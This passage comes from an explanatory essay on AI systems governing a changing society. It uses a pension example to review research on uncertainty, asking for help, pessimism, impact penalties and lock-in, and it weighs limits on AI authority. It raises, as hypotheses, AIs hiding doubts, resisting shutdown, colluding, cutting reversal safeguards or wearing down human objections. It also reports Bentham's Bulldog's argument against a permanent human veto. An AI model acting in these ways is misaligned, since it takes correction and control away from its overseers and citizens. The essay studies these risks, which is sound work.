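But a value can stop applying properly to a case that looks ordinary. The old pension system had many records of 67-year-olds who had never had a paid job, mostly because they had cared for relatives, and it gave them a small allowance. After automation, a record with the same entries may belong to someone who never had the chance of a job. The allowance might now be unfair, but the AI couldn't detect that by measuring how unusual the record is. Monitoring the whole population would show such records rising from 2% to 60%, but not whether the rule still made sense.

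| | The value applies as before | The value no longer applies in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | A claim from a retired nurse | A claim from someone who never had the chance of a job |
| Looks unfamiliar | A claim in a new currency | A claim from a digital copy of a dead pensioner |

An alarm for unfamiliar conditions would correctly flag the case of the digital copy. It would also flag the currency, which would be a harmless false alarm, but it would miss the case of the person who never had the chance of a job.

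CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin that researchers had moved, has the same difficulty. Plaut and his colleagues let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level and compared rules for when it should ask. Asking when several models disagreed, or when the input fell outside a boundary drawn around the training data, did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent gave even its most likely action a low probability worked better. So did giving the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, which made it more likely to have asked the longer it went without finishing. Plaut suspects that the usual methods failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than they were designed to detect. He also notes that the fixed-chance rule worked only because running past the coin did no harm. The rule would be useless if the first wrong action were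 dangerous.

Concept extrapolation requires an AI to keep several interpretations of "contribution" and notice when they conflict. An AI that did this would come closer to detecting changes that matter for values.

### Do language models know their limits?

Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions and compared their confidence with their accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Models with only general training on text were well calibrated, but models trained further for chat were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than less capable ones. Chat models still tended to be more confident when they were correct, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A pension office could therefore use a chat model's confidence to decide which cases to check,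 even though it couldn't treat the figure as a probability.

They also tested whether models would stop when a task became risky. Twelve models used tools in 144 simulated tasks, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit if you can't rule out harm or need more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

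The Gemini, Claude and GPT models improved most, by 0.64 on average. Plaut points out that the tests didn't include an instruction that only asked the models to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

These tests are from 2025, and newer models may do better. The tests also provide little evidence about values. A model could judge perfectly how much chemistry it knows and still be confident in a reading of "contribution" that people would reject. A dishonest AI might also hide its doubts. Plaut accepts this and intends his approach as part of training an AI to cooperate, not as a way to detect one that doesn't.

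### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try everything and learn from the results. This works badly if a single mistake can be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner with two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

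Plaut and colleagues also criticise a common way of measuring a learner's loss, which compares its results with the best it could have done in the situations it actually reached. If a bad action leaves the learner in a situation where nothing it does makes any difference, its record from then on looks perfect. An AI that ruined a society could therefore get a perfect score for how it governed afterwards. They instead compare the AI's total reward with what a human mentor would have achieved from the same starting point.

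Having a mentor is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an AI that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions spread over 10,000 kinds of case, and advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. The AI asks so rarely that it has to guess almost every time, and half its guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the AI's chance of avoiding one is about four in a million.

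To do better, the AI needs advice that also applies to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that if the mentor's action is right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one. They also assume that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm uses an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor when a situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already given relevant advice. It also asks occasionally at random to keep learning.

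In the 2025 paper, the bounds on the AI's expected loss and number of questions are, up to a constant factor,

loss: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Sⁿ).

T is the number of decisions, and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. L measures how quickly advice loses its value as situations become less alike, and d measures how complicated the mentor's way of deciding is. The number σ is smaller when new situations can bunch together in unexpected places. S is the distance between the two most different situations the AI meets.

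The power of T is slightly below 1, so the average loss and the rate of asking both fall towards zero. They can fall very slowly, though. If we ignore everything in the second bound except the power of T, the AI would ask about these shares of its decisions:

| Features needed to describe a situation | One million decisions | One billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
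| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten features, a billion decisions would produce 390 million questions. At 40 questions an hour each, about 5,400 officials would need a year to answer them all. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and expect that giving the AI initial data would improve the bounds considerably.

The term Sⁿ matters especially for an AI that changes society. With ten features, this term would become 1,024 times as large if the AI's reforms doubled the distance between the most different situations it met. This is an upper bound, so the AI might need to ask far fewer questions, but advice from the old society still might not be enough.

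The method suits the daily work of a pension office, where an AI handles many similar claims and experienced officials can advise on the unusual ones. It is less suited to deciding whether to replace the whole system, because a low average loss over many decisions is little help with a single large one. The AI would at least ask parliament, but it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, and parliament may never have faced such a choice either. The proof also assumes that the mentor has a fixed way of deciding, which may not be true of people who have lived through earlier reforms.

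The method also relies on a perfect measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description would represent the two as very different. Likewise, a good description of the 67-year-old without a work record would include the state of the job market. But each extra feature raises n, and someone has to know that the feature matters.

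### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter study an agent that is cautious because it is pessimistic. The agent has many world models and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

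Suppose the AI has four models of what the new pension would do, and the old pension has a value of 0.6 in all of them.

| World model | Probability | Value of the new pension |
|---|---|---|
| The fund grows steadily | 60% | 0.9 |
| The fund grows slowly | 30% | 0.7 |
| Young people stop training for the jobs that remain | 9% | 0.2 |
| The fund collapses | 1% | 0 |

The new pension has an average value of 0.77, so an ordinary planner would adopt it. A pessimistic agent with β at 85% would consider only the two most probable models, and it would also adopt the pension, because the pension's worst value in those models is 0.7. With β at 95%, the agent would also consider the model in which young people stop training, so it would keep the old system.

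The agent sometimes lets a mentor act for it. It randomly picks a world model and a model of the mentor, weighted by their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this estimate beats the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance by a random margin, or if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, but they can't say how long either takes.

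Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For an event E that the agent's models are rich enough to recognise, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the probability that the agent gives the true world model at the start. A second model makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is its starting probability divided by w. Experience can't refute the second model before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids E. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a guarantee of 99% requires a β of at least 99.999%, and a β of 99.9% gives no guarantee at all.

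The result is attractive for a governing AI because the designers don't have to describe E or know that it would be bad. If no government has ever destroyed its records of people's work, a pessimistic enough AI probably won't do so unless its mentor does it first. But the proof applies equally to good and bad events. A country in which no old person is poor might be just as unprecedented, and the AI would have the same reason to avoid it.

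Pessimism could also help when the AI's values are in doubt, because each world model predicts rewards as well as events. One model might base the reward on what pensioners report about their lives, and another on what the people who approved the AI's values would think of those lives. A pessimistic AI that considered both models plausible would judge the reform by the lower predicted reward. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about agents that might seize control of their own rewards, but they describe it as informal and call for more rigour.

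Their proofs assume that one of the agent's models is true of the world. They suggest a set of models large enough to make this assumption fairly safe, but no real computer could do the calculations for a set that large. A practical AI would have to use a much smaller set, which might not include the institutions that appear thirty years into its rule.

### Keeping future options open

Another approach is to reward an AI for leaving people able to do other things later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. A simple version would give the AI a reason to interfere when someone else was about to make a task impossible. They therefore give no reward for tasks that would be impossible in a default case, such as the AI doing nothing.

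*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such methods, gives a formula that amounts to giving each task a credit of γ^max(N, N₀). N is the number of steps the task would now take, N₀ is the number it would take by default, and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.95, and the pension reform destroys the records of people's work.

| Possible future task | Years needed by default | Years needed after the reform | Credit by default | Credit after the reform |
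|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay pensions by years worked | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Raise the pension age | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pay everyone the same | 5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Keep a miners' fund that is closing anyway | Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AI loses 0.64 of credit because going back to the old system would take so long. If it kept the records and could go back in two years, it would lose only 0.10. It gains nothing by making equal pensions easier to introduce or by saving the miners' fund.

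This favours reforms that people can undo, and nobody has to define a good pension. But it measures what the AI could do, and Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent can take drastic actions while keeping its own options open. An AI that could rebuild the old pension system in a week would lose little credit for scrapping it, even if no human official still knew how the system worked. Measuring what people could do without the AI would be safer.

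There is also little evidence that such measures work in anything like a society. Krakovna and colleagues tested theirs in small grid worlds, where it prevented side effects better than penalising irreversible actions did. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended a related penalty to more chaotic games and found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly chosen goal was enough to avoid harmful side effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still considers these measures limited to fairly simple settings, because they require observing the whole state of the world.

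*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do favours for one team that might harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. When agents instead received feedback about the errors their earlier work had caused, they seemed able to keep helping in safer ways. Such feedback would take much longer to arrive after a pension reform.

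### When the job is to change things

A penalty on change conflicts with much of what a government is for. The usual compromise is for the AI to maximise V − μP, where V is the value of a plan, P is its impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. Suppose the full pension reform has a value of 10 and an impact of 8, and a reversible version that keeps the old records has a value of 8 and an impact of 2. The AI would choose the full reform if μ were below ⅓, the reversible version if μ were between ⅓ and 4, and no reform if μ were above 4.

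Naiff and Goel suggest starting with a very high μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They worry that the AI might go straight from useless to dangerous as μ falls. Its overseers might also lower μ too far without noticing, if the AI could foresee harm that they couldn't.

The measure may work better as an alarm than as a deterrent. Naiff and Goel think people agree more readily about how much an action would change than about whether the change is good. Supporters and opponents of the pension reform would both call it a big change, so an AI could send it to parliament without deciding who was right. Naiff and Goel also propose counting an action as high-impact if anyone would consider it so. In a large country, however, somebody would consider almost any action high-impact, so parliament would need a less sensitive rule.

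A transformed society might even have a different idea of what counts as a big change. Naiff and Goel note that private blasphemy seems momentous to a believer but trivial to someone who has lost their faith. Destroying the nation's work records might seem just as trivial after thirty years without jobs.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

All three methods need something safe to compare with or fall back on, but inaction would steadily drain the old pension fund. Suppose the fund holds 100 billion credits and loses 4 billion a year as the population ages. If an AI waits ten years because it is uncertain, the fund will have 60 billion left.

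Impact measures need a default world to compare with, and Naiff and Goel find a fault in each of the usual choices.

| Default world | What could go wrong with pensions |
|---|---|
| Society on the day the AI took over | The AI tries to prevent changes that would have come anyway, such as people having fewer children |
| Society as it would be if the AI had never acted | The AI tries to undo its own old reforms, although families have planned their lives around them |
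| Society as it will be if the AI does nothing more | Monthly payments count as interference, because without the AI they would stop |

Doing nothing can be dangerous, as Naiff and Goel illustrate with a self-driving car that would crash on a bend if it took no action. A better default for a governing AI would be to keep carrying out existing policy, for example by paying pensions under the present rules while it asks for advice. This avoids sudden disasters, but the pension fund can still run down in the meantime, so any request for advice needs a deadline and somebody with the authority to answer.

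### Many small steps

An AI could also transform the pension system without taking a step that looked unusual. If it moved 2% of the population to the new pension each year, 60% would be on it after 30 years. A detector that compared each year with the previous one would never find a large difference.

The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues use is harder to fool, because it compares the present only with situations in which the mentor gave advice, not with every situation the AI has been through. Suppose each reform moves society in the same direction by 0.4 of the distance that triggers a question to the mentor. The AI would ask at the third reform, when society had moved 1.2 times that distance. But the situation it asked about would then become the new point of comparison. After 30 reforms, the AI would have asked ten times, and society would be 12 times the trigger distance from where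 it began. Each answer might have come from people who were already used to the previous change.

Cohen and Hutter define events by the whole history, so "more than half of old people are on the new pension" can count as a single unprecedented event. A sufficiently pessimistic AI would probably refuse to take the step that caused it. But the guarantee covers only the AI's own decisions. If the AI raised the figure to 49.9% and a minister approved the next routine transfer, the minister would cause the event, perhaps without noticing.

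Always comparing current society with the one in which people first checked the AI's values would reveal the accumulated change. But after fifty years almost everything would look unfamiliar, including changes the AI didn't cause, and an AI that stopped whenever it saw something unfamiliar could hardly govern. It would be more practical to use a comparison with recent conditions to guide daily decisions, and the comparison with the original society to trigger a full public review each time the difference reached a preset level.

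### Slower, reversible and local reform

People who want an AI to govern can reply that it needn't impose a new pension on everybody at once. The closest formal model of this gradual approach is an algorithm that Plaut designed with Sarah Liaw for an AI that has nobody to ask. The AI starts from a situation in which its policy is known to work. In each new situation, it can follow that policy or fall back on a safe one that gains nothing. It explores only situations close enough to the starting point that a mistake can't do too much harm, and it learns which of them to avoid. With more time, it can explore further out.

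Plaut and Liaw prove that the AI's average loss compared with the best possible choices falls towards zero. They assume that results worsen gradually with distance from the starting point, and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The second assumption fails when the AI's own decisions change the conditions it faces. A government also may not have a safe policy to fall back on, as the example of the shrinking pension fund shows.

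Introducing a reform region by region limits the damage if the harm appears quickly. Suppose a country has 20 regions and introduces a new pension in one more each year. If a serious fault shows up after five years, six regions will have the new system and 14 can still avoid it. If the fault takes 20 years or more to appear, every region will already have it. Waiting 40 years between the first region and the second would solve this problem, but most of today's pensioners would never receive the new pension.

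Regional trials also give the AI a comparison, which helps it separate its own effects from outside changes. But results from one region may not hold for a whole country. People could move there when they turned 65, and a fund that could easily support one region might be unable to support 20. A trial could show within a year whether payments arrived on time and whether fewer old people were poor, but not how children who had always known their pension wouldn't depend on work would plan their lives.

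Keeping the reform reversible protects better against these slow effects. The country could keep recording the useful work people do, retain staff who know how to run the old system, and set aside enough money to restart it. Even then, reversal gets harder with time. Someone who gave up paid work at 30 because of the new pension can't get those years back at 60, and it would be cruel to return her to a system that paid according to years worked. The country would also have to pay for records and staff it might never need. An AI trying to run pensions efficiently could easily regard them as waste, so people would need to keep it from cutting them.

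## Do human rulers face the same problem, and would limits on AI authority help?

Human governments also lead people into conditions where nobody has tested their values. For centuries, most English families expected children to help earn the family's living, often by scaring birds or minding animals on a farm. From the 1770s, factory owners built water-powered cotton mills and employed large numbers of children, many of whom worked twelve hours a day or more. By the old standard, these children were still helping to earn a living. Parliament passed laws in 1802 and 1819, but almost nobody enforced them. It did not ban most textile mills from employing children under nine until 1833, when it also appointed inspectors.

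This case resembles the automated town more closely than the Phillips curve or the spruce forests do. Farm work could be harsh, but children often did it alongside their parents, and the seasons limited its hours. In the mills, children still earned money, but they lost their parents' company and the seasonal limits on their hours. Until then, nobody had needed to decide which part of children's work they approved of.

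If governing in untested conditions disqualifies an AI, it seems to disqualify every parliament since the Industrial Revolution too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that much older inventions also changed values. Farming brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism.

The objection is right that the problem isn't special to AI. But Britain did restrict child labour after about sixty years. Whether AI rule would be worse depends on whether a governing AI would be more or less likely than human rulers to correct a mistake like this, and on how much harm it would do first.

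### How fast would society change?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how AI could speed up research. According to the paper, a century of technological progress in ten years looks likely even on conservative assumptions.

The best current measurements come from AI research. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted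 most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by shortening their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers, with no human researchers, than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

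Other sciences may speed up less. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI can suggest experiments much faster than people can run them. The measured speed-up is about twofold and concerns AI research, while a tenfold speed-up across technology is still a forecast.

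Faster change is dangerous because some harms still take just as long to appear. If a country reforms its schools once a decade and the effects take 30 years to show, it will have made three more reforms by the time it can judge the first, or thirty if it reforms them ten times as often.

New technology would reach a country with a human government too, and a parliament would probably struggle with it more than an AI would. A governing AI might even slow technological change. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs with human values would find the pace of change frightening, and that they might be better than people at negotiating an agreement to reduce it. Rapid change is therefore an argument against AI rule only to the extent that the AI causes it.

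### Disagreement and succession

The campaign against long hours in the mills brought together evangelical Tories and radical workers who agreed about little else. Parliament was a poor sample of the country, with no women or mill hands, but its members had grown up in different places and had different interests. A government made of copies of one model would be less varied, as the near-unanimous votes in the all-Claude simulated town suggest. A country could get more variety by using models from rival companies.

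Human rulers also grow old and die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged, so it is unclear how much death contributes to political change.

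AI systems don't age, but companies currently replace their models far more often than voters replace governments. Whether frequent replacement helps depends on who trains and tests the new model. If a governing AI did both, it could pass on its interpretation of "contribution" more faithfully than a king could pass his views to a son. Human succession has a weakness too, because each new generation knows less about the society that came before.

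### The case for handing over to reflective AIs

An AI might well reason better than people about new moral questions. In 1800 it could have interviewed every child in every mill within a week, compared their health with that of farm children, and asked whether families would still approve of child labour if they knew the results. Members of Parliament relied on a few witnesses, and some had friends who owned mills.

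Bentham's Bulldog (the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. He thinks they could also be more intelligent and decide faster. He wants these AIs to be reflective, meaning that they examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result.

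He argues that nearly all past societies did terrible things they considered normal, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. AI advisers might not be enough to correct us, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. The errors that remain are also likely to be the ones people most resist correcting. Human values will change a great deal over long periods unless somebody locks in the present ones, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on everyone after them. He would rather have careful reflection guide that change.

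This proposal partly answers the concern about unchanged values, because a reflective AI could notice that "contribution" had come to mean two things and revise its standard. But it makes the original checks less useful, since the AI may later abandon the values that people tested. People would then be relying on its moral reasoning, which is harder to test than its answers to familiar cases.

Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for handing power to an AI. People would need strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and it would have to be intelligent, good at philosophy, stable in its preferences and open to changing its mind for good reasons. It should also have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people should make the major decisions in consultation with it for a period. These precautions are sensible, but a company operates within laws and families that it didn't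 design, so a good record there is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a society after redesigning both.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AIs' moral reasoning by having philosophers grade their arguments. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. He also describes a plan by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, to train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways, see which does best on questions with known answers, and then ask it about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could ever build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and he ranks current models below philosophy PhD students but above most undergraduates.

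He has serious doubts about these methods himself. Reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still rest on a bad assumption. A method that forecasts well might also be poor at ethics. In a discussion that Forethought published, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-grading would work as well as the plan needs. The discussion also raised the worry that people might reject AIs whose moral conclusions seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. For example, a British factory owner in 1800 might have rejected an AI that objected to child labour.

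Bentham's Bulldog opposes a permanent human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works for questions such as how to stop an epidemic, where the goal is clear, as it is in chess. But people in the automated town disagree about what would count as a good result, so a veto would partly be a way for them to say what they want.

He also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. That might satisfy many people, but it would leave human society under human government. His case for AI rule is therefore stronger for distant places where nobody lives yet than for schools, pensions and family life.

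### Could a bad extension become permanent?

Finnveden and colleagues explain why mistakes under AI rule might last much longer than child labour in the mills did. They list four things that have brought down or changed governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, when Germany lost the war. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

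Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove several threats to a government's survival. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AI officials wouldn't die, and with enough copies in different places, no accident could destroy them all. Loyal AIs could outnumber any rebels and watch for plots. Once people had invented every major technology, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with the support of most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are also more confident that computers could preserve a record of the institution's values than that developers could align such AIs and prevent all drift.

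One proposed method for preventing drift could make a bad extension last. Whenever a new situation arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the relevant facts, and ask for its judgement. This would protect against value drift almost perfectly. But if the original AI had learned that contribution means output, every fresh copy would judge by the same standard, and a thousand years later the institution would still be giving Carla's descendants most of the town's income.

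Finnveden and colleagues also note that a very cautious institution could halt technological and social progress so that it never had to decide a case its original values didn't cover. This would solve the problem in a sense, but only by preventing people from improving society.

A single country governed by an AI would still have neighbours, so the AI's mistakes would be easier to notice and correct than if it governed the whole world. But a mistake that lasted eighty years would still be serious, because it would affect some people for their whole lives.

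Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that keeping humans in power is not obviously safer. He suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. This would help as long as the AI obeyed the law and people still wanted to use that process.

### An AI that only follows instructions

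Carlsmith thinks what kind of AI people build matters more than how perfect its values are. He accepts that a sovereign AI, one that takes no correction from people, would need nearly exact values, because if it pursued slightly wrong ones hard enough, the result could be almost worthless to people.

An AI that safely follows instructions can be wrong about much more than an AI that governs. It might have a strange idea of a good society, but this does little harm if it reliably refuses to seize power or resist correction. Carlsmith wants such an AI to judge each action by whether it follows instructions, rather than try to maximise the number of instructions it follows over time, which would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

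Carlsmith adds that an AI doesn't have to be safe in every possible situation, only in the environment where people use it and with the abilities it has. But an AI that advises a government can change that environment, and he acknowledges that strange motivations are harder to predict in unfamiliar conditions.

An AI that obediently advises people can change society as much as one that rules them directly. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust, which puts AIs in a position to betray people if they chose to, from handing over decisions. He compares handing over decisions to a child king leaving everything to his vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. In one of his scenarios, a human committee has the final say over a superintelligent AI. Whenever the members object,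 the AI patiently explains why they are wrong and they agree, so eventually they stop objecting. A commenter on the essay adds that a president who made every decision himself, but based them all on an AI's briefings, would be in much the same position.

How people use the AI therefore matters a great deal. In the automated town, the council could ask the AI how paying people by output, by effort or by a mixture would affect the town, and then choose. The AI wouldn't need to interpret "contribution" correctly, because people who could see the new conditions would interpret it themselves. If the council instead asked for "the fairest plan" and approved whatever the AI proposed, the AI's interpretation would determine how people were paid, as it would under a sovereign AI.

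An AI that follows instructions can still change what people will ask for. Following instructions makes errors in the AI's own values less dangerous and leaves people a way to change course, but it doesn't by itself reduce how much society changes.

### What would limits on authority achieve?

People already use elections, courts and fixed terms to limit human rulers whose values they can't be sure of. Similar limits on an AI would help in different ways, and all have drawbacks.

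A narrow mandate reduces how much the AI changes the conditions it has to judge. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends minimal goals, such as preventing coups and ending immediate threats to human survival. It also recommends conservative methods that avoid pushing society into unfamiliar conditions, where the AIs may not be aligned. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly proposes that AIs deal with the risks of powerful AI while people keep long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

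A narrow mandate gives up everything useful that the AI might have done outside it. Mandates are also hard to keep narrow. An AI that runs only transport will influence where people live and how often they see their parents. Twenty AIs with narrow jobs could together change society as much as one AI with a broad job.

An expiry date on the AI's authority gives people a deadline for retesting its values. If that authority ended every five years unless parliament renewed it, a bad reading of "contribution" would have less time to do harm. The disadvantages are that the AI might neglect projects that take longer than five years, and that the people deciding on renewal would already have lived under its rule.

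Renewal could also become automatic because nobody else could do the work. A comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't maintain the skill of producing them, and that the loss can go unnoticed because the reviews still sound competent. Suppose 5% of the remaining officials with first-hand experience of running a pension system retire each year and aren't replaced. About 77% would be left after five years and 36% after twenty. A country could therefore refuse renewal most easily at the first few expiry dates, unless it pays people to keep practising.

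Several independent systems can catch errors that one system would miss. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could act on a plan only when leading AIs from different companies agree on it, with investigators checking for collusion. Suppose three systems each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions about new conditions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of questions. They will disagree on 27%, and the government will then have to wait or ask people.

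Their errors probably won't be independent, because all three will have learned from much the same writing about the old society. If half of each system's errors come from a gap they share, they will all be wrong together at least 5% of the time, fifty times as often as if their errors were independent. This limit therefore works better against one company's peculiar values than against the general lack of experience with a new society. Disagreements among the systems could still show people where a concept no longer had a single clear meaning.

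Letting people reverse a governing AI's decisions weakens the premise that its errors are hard to undo. Nobody needs to have predicted the new conditions, because people can react to results. But they will sometimes reverse good decisions, and Bentham's Bulldog expects them to block moral improvements that would benefit animals or digital minds. Waiting for human approval could also be dangerous in an emergency. A country could reduce that danger by letting the AI act first in emergencies and requiring a vote soon afterwards, though some measures would be impossible to undo by then.

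The power to dismiss the AI also has to last when people are satisfied with it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution could protect the right to dismiss the AI in this way and leave other policies open to change. Voters who were happy with the AI would then have to keep a safeguard they saw no need for, so that later generations could still disagree with them.
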